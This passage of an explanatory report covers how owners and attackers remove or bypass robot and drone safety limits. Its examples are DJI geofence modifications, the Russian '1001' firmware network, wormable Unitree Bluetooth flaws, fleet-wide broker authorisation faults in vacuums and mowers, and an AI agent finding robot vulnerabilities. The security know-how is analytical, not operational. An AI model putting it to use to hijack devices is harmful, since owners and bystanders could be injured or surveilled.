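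The statement also said geofencing had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off or landed itself against the pilot's wishes. Finisterre had already complained eight years earlier that DJI called the zones advisory and then enforced them.

DJI had a better argument in Remote ID, a US requirement that drones broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. Murison had defended geofences in 2017 because the police could rarely trace a reckless pilot. Once drones identify themselves, the authorities have a better chance of punishing the pilot, and the maker has less need to prevent the flight. The FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it does not require makers to install geofences. The Remote ID argument only works if owners leave the signal switched on.

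There is little evidence about whether the change caused harm. DJI said it had seen no sign of increased risk in Europe, but gave no figures. Hunterbrook Media points to a collision on 9 January 2025, when a small DJI drone seriously damaged a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. That was four days before the US change, and Hunterbrook does not report that anyone had modified the drone. It explains that a drone has to be online before take-off to learn about a new temporary restriction, so this geofence may have failed without anyone removing it. The accident shows how much damage a small drone can do to an aircraft, but it is not evidence about the effect of DJI's decision or of modifications.

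### Modifications for war

By 2022 some owners had a much stronger reason to change their drones. Russian forces in Ukraine could use AeroScope receivers to find the pilots of DJI drones and fire artillery at them. The receivers pick up a signal that also helps police find reckless pilots. C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) reports that in early May of that year programmers released free software that hid a pilot from these receivers, and that DJI tried to suppress it.

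DJI opposes military use of its products and stopped selling to both countries, but the two armies kept getting its drones through third parties.

The largest known effort to modify DJI drones is Russian. In early July 2023 a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front opened a Telegram channel. A few weeks later it released "1001", a modified version of DJI's firmware for the Mavic 3, a small four-rotor drone that both sides of the war in Ukraine use for reconnaissance and for dropping grenades. By July 2025 the group had reached version 53 and supported several other DJI models. The fullest account is *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* by Oleg Shakirov, who was a visiting scholar at Tufts University when he wrote it.

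The Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov described the first version in Focus' *Росіяни зняли обмеження з китайських дронів Mavic 3*, a Ukrainian news report from August 2023. He called it a serious piece of work that needed no extra circuit boards. The table compares the limits this version removed with those on CopterSafe's list. The second column is inferred from what each limit does.

| Limit or safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | CopterSafe (2017) | "1001" (from 2023) |
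|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zones | Aircraft and sensitive sites | Removed | Removed |
| Maximum height | Aircraft | Removed | Raised to 10 kilometres by default |
| Range and radio power | Other people in the air and on the ground, and other radio users | Tighter European limits removed | Removed |
| Broadcast of the pilot's position | The public, because it makes pilots traceable | Not listed | Switched off |
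| Warning of nearby crewed aircraft | Aircraft | Not listed | Switched off |
| Restrictions on batteries | Mostly the owner | Other makers' batteries allowed | High-capacity batteries allowed |
| Minimum battery temperature for take-off | The owner, and anyone underneath | Removed | Not listed |

"1001" also let the drone take off without satellite positioning, which helps when an enemy is sending false positioning signals.

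The 10-kilometre ceiling is only a setting, and the motors and battery still limit how high the drone can fly. A Ukrainian drone instructor said in OBOZ.UA's *Основная работа ведется с "франкенштейнами"* (2026) that Mavics can overheat and fail after several flights in a row, because DJI designed them for civilian use.

Both Shakirov and Focus report that nobody could return a modified drone to its factory settings. Installing "1001" was therefore permanent, both for the owner who did it and for anyone who later received the drone.

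### Four hundred service centres

Owners had to take their drones to a service centre to get the "1001" firmware, which the group did not put online for public download. An operator there installed it from a laptop supplied by the group. These laptops, which the group called terminals, received new versions from the group's server.

Shakirov thinks the group chose this system to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainian forces. The group didn't fully trust other people with an unrestricted drone, so it took over DJI's role of deciding who could unlock one. Its control was imperfect. Shakirov mentions occasional reports of leaks, and Beskrestnov wrote in 2023 that the Ukrainians were looking forward to capturing a modified drone and copying its software.

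By August 2024 the group claimed to have more than 400 centres. According to DroneXL, it said that most of them were in the war zone and that it had modified more than 90,000 drones since July 2023. It claimed 100,000 later that month, 200,000 on 2 March 2025, and 250,000 by the end of May.

Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows Russian military technology, doubted the figures and said outsiders could not verify them. Shakirov considers them believable. The claims average about 500 drones a day from August 2024 to March 2025, or one or two at each centre. That isn't many for a workshop, so the network could have done the work, but this doesn't show that it did.

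A more recent figure has the same weakness. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus*, a 2026 article on a little-known website, puts the total at more than 400,000 drones since August 2023. The number comes from Bendett, who was relaying Russian military bloggers, and the article advises treating it as a rough estimate. The claims for spring 2025 imply about 560 drones a day, and at that pace the group would have reached 400,000 in early 2026. The new total fits the earlier ones, but that is weak support if the bloggers were repeating the group's own count.

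Even an accurate total would overstate the number of drones in use. The Ukrainian instructor said a Mavic at the front lasts about a week on average. If the Russian ones last as long and go straight into service, 560 new drones a day would keep only about 3,900 in use at any time. Counting drones in storage or training units would raise that number, but it would still be far below 250,000.

### The attack on the distribution servers

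In July 2025 unidentified attackers broke into the servers that supplied firmware to the terminals. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that they displayed false messages on operators' screens and then disabled the system. The group behind the firmware told operators to disconnect their terminals as a precaution, so hundreds of centres had to stop installing it.

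Shakirov estimated that each day of the pause could prevent 500 to 560 modifications. This was his upper estimate of the harm, because it relies on the group's own totals and Russian units also had other ways to modify drones.

The attackers might have done something much worse, because a server that delivers firmware to 400 workshops could also deliver a tampered version, perhaps with a hidden way for an enemy to take control. The group first called this risk "extremely low". It later said it had checked the firmware installed during the week before the attack and found no changes. Shakirov accepts this, and there is no public evidence that the attackers took control of any drone. But the assurance comes from the group that was attacked, which needed soldiers to keep trusting its software.

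Nobody claimed responsibility. Shakirov thought it reasonable to suspect Ukrainian intelligence, which had claimed an attack on another Russian project, COS, in February 2024. The Kyiv Post reported the agency's claim that in the COS attack, servers used to tell friendly drones from enemy ones had failed and Russian troops had lost access to their drones. But Shakirov says only that users could not update their drone controllers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the project's servers with traffic. That would be a smaller disruption, because soldiers can still fly their drones without installing an update.

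### Many changed machines, but no single controller

The volunteers removed the limits, made the change permanent and spread it to many drones. They didn't need a worm that could pass from one drone to another, because the owners wanted the change and an organised service installed it for them. Even if the group exaggerated its total tenfold, it would still have modified 25,000 drones by May 2025.

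However, nobody controlled those drones as a group. Each one had a human pilot, so flying more of them required more pilots. None of the accounts suggests that the volunteers could command a drone after it left the workshop.

The limits were also very different from Asimov's Laws. An unmodified Mavic has a map of airports and other sensitive places but no rule against hurting people, so its geofence would not stop a pilot from dropping a grenade on someone in an open field. "1001" therefore can't show whether owners would be as willing to remove a rule that protects human life, or whether such a rule would be harder to remove.

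Owners removed the limits because they interfered with something the owners wanted to do, such as filming, setting a record or fighting. Some enthusiasts in 2017 spoke of emancipating drones, but nobody in these accounts claimed that a drone deserved to be free.

The difference between 2017 and 2023 suggests that motive has a large effect on how many owners remove the limits. If DJI was right that only a very small minority did so, most peacetime pilots either accepted the geofence or didn't think removing it was worth $200. In the war, the limits could get a pilot killed, and his own side wanted them removed. Installation was also easier, so motive may not explain the whole difference.

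### What owners can fairly claim

The argument that a drone's use is a matter between owner and government depends on the government wanting to restrain the owner. In the war in Ukraine, both governments benefit from drones without limits, so the law is unlikely to replace the protection the maker's software provided. The argument is stronger in peacetime, when aviation law applies and the police have some chance of finding the pilot.

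An owner's claim to repair a machine is easier to defend. DJI has stopped making the Mavic 3, and the Ukrainian instructor said his colleagues now mostly fly "Frankensteins" assembled from two or three damaged drones. A civilian owner with a broken drone and no official spare parts has the same need. If the firmware rejected every part DJI had not approved, the owner would have to discard a repairable drone, but repairing it doesn't require removing a no-fly zone.

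A limit that mostly protects the owner can also matter to other people, because a drone with a poor battery may fall on someone. A limit on flying over runways is at the other extreme, since it mainly protects other people. Murison asked in 2017 about the freedom of airline passengers to fly safely, and owning a drone gives nobody the right to put them at risk.

CopterSafe's founder is a harder case, because he had official permission to fly and DJI's software still stopped him. That justified unlocking one place for one job, but the product he sold unlocked every place permanently, because a modification cannot check whether its user has permission. Some of his customers wanted only to fly where they were permitted, as he did, but their drones could then fly over any airport. The drones' next owners could do the same, and Finisterre put one modified drone up for sale on eBay.

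Finisterre denied that he was encouraging dangerous flights and said he helped rogue pilots no more than someone who sells parts for home-built drones. A person determined to fly over an airport could indeed build a drone with no geofence. But most people buy a finished drone, and DJI's Struwe described the limits as help for "the average responsible person". A geofence can prevent many careless flights even if it stops few determined pilots. Easy modifications weaken that protection when they reach people who would never have built their own drone.

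More owners may soon be able to make such changes themselves. Kommersant's *Гаджеты получили гаражную прошивку* (2026) reports that Russians are using AI systems to alter the software of televisions, internet routers and car displays, much as the owner of a DJI vacuum cleaner used an AI assistant to study his machine. The editor of a technology website told the newspaper that people should be free to do what they like with devices they have bought. This rule works well for most of these projects, since changes such as removing advertisements from a television hurt nobody, but it would work less well for a drone that could hit an aircraft.

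Some AI companies already restrict the use of their models to bypass a product's protections. One man lost his OpenAI account two days after he used ChatGPT to break the protection on his own television. Of almost 600 projects in which people used AI to reverse-engineer a product's software, only 14 relied on open or locally run models, so most of these hobbyists still depend on companies that can refuse to help them.

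## Can a takeover spread from robot to robot?

A worm could spread from robot to robot without workshops like those of the Russian volunteers, but only through a flaw that lets an attacker install software. A flaw that only lets an attacker steer a robot would leave no software on it to infect others.

Between September 2025 and August 2026, three disclosures about Unitree robots raised the possibility of such a worm.

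### UniPwn: four models with the same keys

UniPwn is Makris and Finisterre's name for the Bluetooth flaw they found. Owners use Bluetooth to connect a new Unitree robot to their Wi-Fi. Unitree encrypted the set-up messages with the same keys on every robot, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could communicate with the rest. The robot accepted any nearby device that had the keys as an authorised user, then acted on the information it received without checking it properly, which could give the sender root access.

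The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, states that all four models have firmware with a common origin. If an infection could spread at all, it could therefore pass between a robot dog and a humanoid.

Makris and Finisterre said a takeover could spread from robot to robot, and called the flaw "wormable". But the simple attack they published only restarts a robot, and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's article does not describe a test in which one robot infected another. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry for the same flaw in a public database, lists a proof of concept and marks the attack as not automatable. That rating conflicts with the description "wormable", because a worm has to work automatically. The entry does not explain the rating, but the reason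 may be that the first attacker has to be near a robot.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to robots soon. INCIBE's record lists firmware up to version 1.4.4 on the humanoids and 1.1.8 on the four-legged models as vulnerable, but does not confirm that later versions are safe. Makris said that before going public he had also tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but received no answer.

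### The demonstration in Shanghai

In late 2025, DARKNAVY, a security research company based in Singapore and Shanghai, reportedly spread an attack from one robot to another on stage at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, the team hijacked a humanoid by speaking to it. The humanoid then used short-range radio to attack a second robot that was not connected to the network, and took it over within minutes. After a hostile command, one of the robots walked up to a mannequin and hit it, but the article doesn't make clear which one.

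The evidence that the attack spread from one robot to another is second-hand. Slashdot summarised an article on another website, which relied on the Chinese business news service Yicai Global. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also mentions robots spreading attacks at GEEKCon, but it is another short summary.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes the takeover of a single robot in front of a Yicai reporter. DARKNAVY's Shipei Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao does not mention a second robot.

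Qu and two colleagues presented their work on Unitree's robots at a hacker congress in Hamburg that December. Qu's summary of the talk covers takeovers by Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, another type of radio and the internet, but not an attack by one robot on another. heise's *39C3*, a German news report on the talk, describes a botnet of thousands of robots as only theoretically possible. The jump in Shanghai may still have happened, since a summary can leave things out, but a team that had already passed an attack from robot to robot would have had good reason to mention it.

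The Hamburg talk revealed a flaw in the radio link between a G1 and its handheld controller. The link had no encryption and only weak checks on who was sending commands. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers used it to control a G1 without touching the robot or knowing its pairing password. Unitree told them that it could fix the flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so it may never repair the robots it has already sold. As heise describes it, the flaw gives an attacker control of the robot but not of its computer, so it probably could not spread a worm without another flaw.

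### UniBLEed: a jump between two robots

The best evidence that a takeover can spread comes from UniBLEed, an attack that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published on 27 August 2026. He took over one Unitree G1 humanoid robot and had it attack another. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested this on two G1s in one room. Both were the EDU version, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the ordinary G1.

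With UniBLEed, an attacker needed a separate key for each G1 to change its network settings over Bluetooth. But Unitree's server would provide the key to anyone with an account, without checking that the person owned the robot, so giving each robot its own key didn't help. Laflamme then used errors in the robot's software to get root access to the computer that controls its movement.

Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the takeover on four robots but tested the spread between robots on only two. *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), from the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits, describes an infection that passes from each G1 to the next "and so on indefinitely". A test with two robots can't show this, because it would take at least a third to show that a newly infected robot infects others without help.

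Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could turn off collision detection and other safety checks on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). The warning appears in a list of things an attacker could do, and Paganini does not report that Laflamme tested it.

Unitree handled this disclosure much better than the previous one. It fixed its server about two months after Laflamme reported the problem and paid him at least $5,000, and he called their cooperation close to ideal. According to Qiao, the company had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, which may partly explain the difference.

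The server repair stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, even on robots that nobody had updated, because an infected G1 could no longer get the next robot's key from Unitree. UniPwn did not need to get a key from Unitree, since anyone with the shared keys already had everything needed to approach the next robot.

The Hacker News reported that, after the repair, an attacker could still succeed with the owner's account or with a key obtained in some other way, and that nobody had confirmed which firmware version fixed the robot's own flaws. The latest information is in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a 4 December article on a small British website, which reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version is supposed to block the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it himself.

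An owner who updated a G1 to escape UniPwn may have installed a version with the flaws that Laflamme found. According to Xakep, he found them in versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and 1.4.5 comes immediately after the last version that INCIBE lists as vulnerable to UniPwn.

### "Could spread" and "has spread"

The table separates four levels of evidence for a worm.

| | Takeover of one robot | Jump to a second | Onward to a third | Worm among robots in use |
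|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Demonstrated | Claimed as possible | Claimed as possible | None reported |
| DARKNAVY | Demonstrated | Reported second-hand | Not reported | None reported |
| UniBLEed | Demonstrated on four robots | Demonstrated once, in one room | Claimed as possible | None reported |

Rescana, a security company, published a "critical active exploitation alert" about Laflamme's two flaws. The headline implies that criminals were already using them, which appears to contradict the last column. But the alert's list of internet addresses, described as real indicators that someone has compromised a robot, includes Laflamme's own write-up, a news site and a Reddit discussion. Finding these addresses in a network log would show only that someone had been reading about the flaws.

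CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026), an entry in a security company's threat feed, notes that the Bluetooth flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its absence from that list doesn't rule out a secret attack. A worm that only listened through the robots' microphones might go unnoticed for months because the robots would behave normally, whereas one that made them hit people would be obvious within minutes.

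Many robots may also remain vulnerable to flaws that are already public. In December 2026 a group connected to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of security flaws in robots and AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of its 255 entries about robots describe attacks that work over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 had confirmed evidence of a fix. A flaw in a rare laboratory machine counts as much as one in a popular vacuum cleaner, so these figures don't show how many robots are vulnerable. They also don't show how many of the network attacks one robot could carry out on another.

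### How many robots would each one infect?

Whether a worm spreads outside the laboratory depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected one meets. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people that one case of a disease goes on to infect. For robots it is roughly

R = k × p

where k is the number of vulnerable robots that an infected robot meets before someone discovers and isolates it, and p is the chance that it succeeds in infecting each one. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow. If R is below 1, each round of infections is on average smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out.

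The inputs below are illustrative, because none of the three teams measured k or p. In a warehouse where an infected robot meets 30 vulnerable ones and succeeds 80% of the time, R is 30 × 0.8 = 24. Among robots in scattered homes, most never come within range of another, so k might be 0.1. R is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An outbreak that starts with one robot has an average total size of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

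which is 1 / 0.92, or about 1.09 robots. An attacker who drove around the suburbs and infected 100 robots by hand would end up with about 109.

Both examples have the same flaw and the same chance of success, so "wormable" alone does not indicate how far an infection will spread. Most of the obstacles that TechRadar lists, such as distance, separate networks and different firmware versions, reduce k. They protect scattered homes well but are much weaker in a warehouse, where a company may have bought all its robots from one maker, put them on one network and updated them on the same day.

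Updating only some of the robots would also do little in the warehouse. If the company updated half of them, R would still be 12. To get R below 1, the company would have to update at least 29 of the 30.

A worm's chance of success is probably lower than a researcher's, because nobody is there to try again when a step fails. If a takeover has five steps and each works 95% of the time, all five succeed in about 77% of attempts. If each step works only 80% of the time, that falls to 33%. Even at 33%, R would be about 10 in the warehouse, so an unreliable worm could still infect most of the robots there.

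The value of 24 applies only to the first robot. Once it has infected 24 of its 30 neighbours, only six are left, so the outbreak soon runs out of targets. The worm can't spread further unless an infected robot comes within range of robots elsewhere.

### How quickly would a warehouse fall?

Staff who notice an outbreak need time to stop it. The logistic model, which biologists use for populations that grow until they run out of room, gives a rough idea of how much time they would have. It assumes that every robot can reach every other and that nobody intervenes. The number infected after t minutes is

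I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−rt))

where N is the total number of robots and r is the rate at which each infected robot infects others at the start. For illustration, suppose that there are 40 robots, one of them is infected, and each infected robot at first infects one more every 10 minutes, so that r is 0.1 per minute.

| Minutes since the first infection | Robots infected, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
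| 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 14 |
| 37 | 20 |
| 60 | 36 |

Half the robots are infected after about 37 minutes. Growth is close to exponential at first, but it slows as more attacks reach robots that are already infected.

If staff switched off the healthy robots after 20 minutes, they would save 34 of the 40, but waiting until 40 minutes would save only about 17. If an infected robot needed 2 minutes instead of 10 to infect another, half the robots would be infected in a little over 7 minutes, which is probably too fast for anyone to find out what is wrong and react.

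In the same model, a robot that infects another every 10 minutes would need about four hours to infect 24 others, the warehouse's R, even if it never ran out of targets. If staff isolated each infected robot within 10 minutes, each would infect only about one other on average, and the outbreak might die out. An attacker who wants to take over many robots therefore has a reason to keep them behaving normally until the worm has finished spreading.

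Updates may not help robots that the worm has already infected. Makris warned that an intruder could secretly stop a Unitree robot from installing new firmware. A patch sent out during an outbreak would then protect only the uninfected robots, and someone would have to remove the worm from the others one at a time.

### The smart lamps of 2016

The closest precedent for a robot worm involved light bulbs. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues studied Philips Hue lamps, which communicate by short-range radio. A bug let them take installed lamps away from their owners' networks at a distance, although the lamps should have accepted such a request only from a device close by. Using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars, they also extracted the single key that Philips used to protect new firmware, which let them install altered software. As with UniPwn, every device shared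 a secret and the check on nearby devices failed.

Ronen and colleagues made lamps in a university building flicker from a moving car more than 70 metres away. They also fixed their equipment to a drone, launched it 350 metres from an office building, and made the lamps there flash SOS in Morse code. Both attacks came from the researchers' own equipment, so they do not show how far one lamp could infect another. The researchers report that they developed and verified an infection that passes directly between neighbouring lamps, but they did not release it in a city.

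The researchers used percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join into a single connected network, to estimate how an infection would spread between lamps in a city. In a city the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres, it would die out if there were fewer than about 15,000 lamps at random locations. With more lamps, it would spread everywhere, perhaps within minutes. They thought Paris almost certainly had more than that already. They told Philips how the attack worked, and the company fixed the takeover bug and issued an update.

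The threshold works out at about 143 lamps per square kilometre. If a lamp's signal carried 100 metres, an illustrative figure, each lamp would have about 4.5 others in range. If every attack succeeded, R would be above 1 with slightly more than one lamp in range, but the worm needs more than that because neighbouring lamps have many of the same neighbours. By the time it infects a lamp, it has already reached several of the lamps around it. For machines that stay in one place, k × p therefore overestimates how far a worm will get.

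Humanoids are far from this density. Suppose one robot can infect another only within 30 metres, because walls and bodies weaken Bluetooth. Each robot then covers about a tenth of the area the lamp did, and the threshold for the same city rises to about 167,000 robots. Qu's team put total sales of the G1 at more than 50,000, according to heise. If sales are near that figure, Unitree has sold too few G1s to reach the threshold, even if all of them were in Paris. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that humanoids are still a tiny part of robot production.

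Robots differ from lamps in two ways that help a worm spread. Buyers keep them in groups, in laboratories and warehouses, so the density at one site can be very high even if the city has few robots overall. Robots also move, so while a lamp can infect only the lamps around it, a G1 that its owner takes to a trade fair could come near dozens of others in a day and carry the infection home.

R can also describe spread between sites. Suppose that one infected warehouse in 20 sends an infected robot to another vulnerable site before anyone notices. R between sites is then 0.05, and an outbreak reaches an average of 1.05 sites, even if it infects every robot at each one. With these illustrative figures, a worm could be a disaster for one company while barely affecting others. A fault in the maker's servers would give an attacker a better route to robots at a thousand sites.

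## Can one fault in a maker's servers hand over a whole fleet?

An outsider usually can't connect directly to a robot vacuum, because the home's router blocks incoming connections. So the vacuum opens a connection to its maker's server and keeps it open, and the owner's phone connects to the same server. When the owner taps "clean the kitchen" on the train home, the command goes to the server, which passes it to the vacuum. The same server can send commands to every other vacuum connected to it.

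### Two checks on every command

DroneXL (2026) explains how a message broker works under MQTT, a widely used standard for connected devices. Every message has a topic, a label such as "commands for vacuum 1234". The vacuum subscribes to that topic, and the broker forwards every message with that label to it. The vacuum publishes its battery level, position and map under other topics, and the owner's app subscribes to those.

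A broker should check who is connecting (authentication) and what that person or device may do, such as which robots it may command (authorisation). Authentication usually relies on a secret token or digital certificate stored on the phone or robot.

Suppose a maker has 10,000 vacuums online. If its broker checks both that a token is genuine and that it belongs to the vacuum being commanded, someone who extracts the token from one vacuum can command only that vacuum. If the broker checks only that the token is genuine, the same token can command all 10,000. The intruder can get one by buying a vacuum, since each comes with a genuine token.

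Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages on their way to and from the broker, but a broker without the second check will still send those messages to anyone who logs in.

### About 7,000 vacuums and one token

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used the token from his own Romo vacuum to connect his PlayStation-controller app to DJI's broker. According to Lichtenberg, the broker also accepted the token for nearly 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people in 24 countries.

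*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a Verge article republished by Digitpatrox, describes a live demonstration that Azdoufal gave to a reporter. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The reporter wondered whether Azdoufal's AI coding assistant had made the robots up, and gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo. Azdoufal, who was in another country, correctly said that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total was more than 10,000 devices.

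The reporter confirmed that thousands of vacuums were sending Azdoufal their data, but the demonstration is weaker evidence that he could control strangers' vacuums. DJI had already blocked that access, so he couldn't drive the colleague's Romo or see through its camera. He showed the reporter live video from his own vacuum and said he had tested remote control and video earlier with a friend.

DJI says it found the fault itself in late January and issued a first repair on 8 February. That repair didn't reach all its servers. The company told The Verge that the problem was solved, but a demonstration about half an hour later showed that it wasn't. A second repair on 10 February covered the rest of the servers, and owners didn't have to do anything. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI later paid $30,000 to an unnamed researcher for one discovery,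 and that Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email.

DJI's own account of the case, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, lists three security certifications that the Romo already had. If it had them before February, the assessors either missed the fault or did not examine the broker's permissions.

### Shark vacuums that could command one another

A similar fault in Shark vacuums gave an intruder root access, which is more power than Azdoufal had. Azdoufal's access was roughly what each vacuum's owner had.

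A researcher who calls himself tokay0 took the digital certificate from one Shark vacuum and found that the broker, which relays messages to the vacuums, would let him use it to send commands to others. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that he tested this only on vacuums he had bought. He took over a second model and watched its camera feed as it drove around.

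Each certificate worked only within one server region. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that Amazon, whose servers Shark uses, groups its data centres into isolated regions. Someone commanding vacuums in another region would need a certificate from there.

Tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. He takes the replies from 673,816 vacuums, 44% of the total, as a sign that they have the feature he used to run commands. He did not take them over, so 673,816 is an estimate of how many an intruder could have commanded.

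The vacuum he took over was a newer model. Its own certificate was correctly restricted and could not be used to command other vacuums, but the vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the older model's certificate. Tokay0 thinks SharkNinja, the maker, corrected the permissions for new products without replacing the old certificates. A maker that does this leaves its new robots exposed for as long as the old certificates work.

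This type of mistake was well known. An Amazon audit tool detects permissions this broad and rates them as critical. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), a security tester calls the fault "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

Tokay0 privately sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March and published them on 13 July. The company fixed the fault on its servers, by his record on 20 July, one week after he published the details and more than four months after he sent them. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the fault.

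### Pudu's delivery robots

Pudu's servers for restaurant and hospital robots had the same flaw in August 2025. BobDaHacker reports that the servers checked whether a request came with a valid token, but not whether the sender had permission to use the robot. Someone with a token could therefore send another customer's robot to a different place, cancel its tasks or change its settings.

BobDaHacker imagined several consequences, including hospital robots taking medicine to the wrong place and criminals holding a restaurant's robots to ransom. Neither is known to have happened. The report is the researcher's own, but Pudu acknowledged the vulnerability in a reply and fixed it two days later.

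BobDaHacker accused Pudu of ignoring warnings until its largest customers heard about the problem. The researcher withdrew the accusation after meeting with the company, because the first emails had never reached the right people. Pudu then created an address for security reports. A maker can fix this kind of fault quickly, but only if someone there reads the warning.

A Pudu robot could have carried medicine to the wrong ward without breaking any of its built-in limits.

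### Lawnmowers with a shared password

Yarbo's yard robots cut grass, blow leaves and clear snow. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, who had helped find the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, showed that every Yarbo robot had the same password for root access. TechRadar reports that he plotted more than 11,000 devices on a live map, and that researchers remotely hijacked a 200-pound (90-kilogram) mower outside a family's home. WFMD, an American radio station, reports a lower figure, roughly 6,000 affected robots, and says Yarbo accepted the core technical findings.

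Makris also told The Verge, in an article that The Verge Today reproduces, that a hacker can override the emergency stop by sending a command that unlocks the mower after someone presses its red button. If so, the button depends on software, and the mower may start again while the person who pressed the button is reaching towards the blades.

Yarbo built remote access into the robots so its engineers could diagnose and repair them. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that the company at first defended this as a deliberate design decision. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a database entry on the flaw, describes the access as hidden and undocumented, and says owners could not switch it off or remove it with a factory reset.

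Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot, also had an undisclosed remote-access service, whose existence became public in 2025. Such a service is dangerous even if its permissions work correctly, because anyone who obtains the maker's credentials has the maker's access, and owners who don't know about the service can't watch for misuse.

### From one lawnmower to 267

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo et al., 2026) gives the full results of the tests that Lucas Apa described for IOActive. The researchers used CAI, an open-source AI agent that Alias Robotics develops for finding security flaws. The agent searched for ways to connect to each robot, tested them for weaknesses and tried to combine what it found into a working attack.

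| Robot | Flaws found | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | Access to 267 mowers through the maker's broker |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton | 12 | Motor commands over Bluetooth without a login |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | Motor commands and firmware data over Bluetooth without a login |

The lawnmower is the clearest example of how access to one robot can lead to access to a fleet. The agent got root access to the test mower over the local network and found the login that every Hookii mower used for the company's broker. The broker's administrator account was also poorly protected, and the agent used it to list 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. The researchers do not report driving anyone else's mower.

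A home firewall could not have prevented this, because the mower has its own mobile-phone connection. The researchers found no documented way for an owner to turn that connection off.

The agent also found some of the maker's passwords on the exoskeleton. One opened a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails, some of which contained recovery codes for payment accounts. An intruder might use these codes to attack the company and, through it, more of its customers.

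Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report their findings to all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers.

### Has AI removed the need for expertise?

The agent took about 7 hours in total to find these 38 flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, less than a normal working week. These figures don't support their claim that finding the flaws would once have taken months of specialised research. They add that several specialists would share the work, which brings the total to some weeks of paid time. On the exoskeleton, a separate team of people got similar results in about 5 hours.

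An agent that works almost five times as fast still helps an attacker a lot, and the attacker could run several at once. But the times are approximate, and the team did not measure them under controlled conditions. The total of 38 also includes two failures to comply with data-protection law, two flaws the researchers identified from the exoskeleton's app without a working attack, and one flaw they saw once and could not reproduce.

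The agent's speed also doesn't show that it can replace expertise, because the people guiding it already worked in robot security. A better test would give the same robots to people with no security training, half with the agent and half without, and compare how many in each group succeeded.

Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in this claim too. The company sells a defensive product called the Robot Immune System, and the paper concludes that such products need to become AI agents. A European grant for that product helped pay for the research.

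Azdoufal's case is in some ways better evidence. He had nothing to sell, and he told The Verge that he wasn't a security professional. He used a general coding assistant and reached far more robots than the Alias team did. But he was a software engineer, and DJI's broker was so open that he found the other vacuums by accident. The two cases suggest that AI has made simple faults much easier to find, which matters because so many robots have them. They don't show that a beginner could defeat a well-protected fleet.

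AI can also help the makers. A missing permission check is a logic bug, an error that makes software do the wrong thing without crashing, and older automated tools often miss such bugs. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models, given the source code but no hints, had found 11 of 21 known logic bugs in existing software. A robot maker has the code for its own servers and an outsider usually doesn't, so the maker has the advantage in finding these bugs if it looks for them.

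### Updates as a second route

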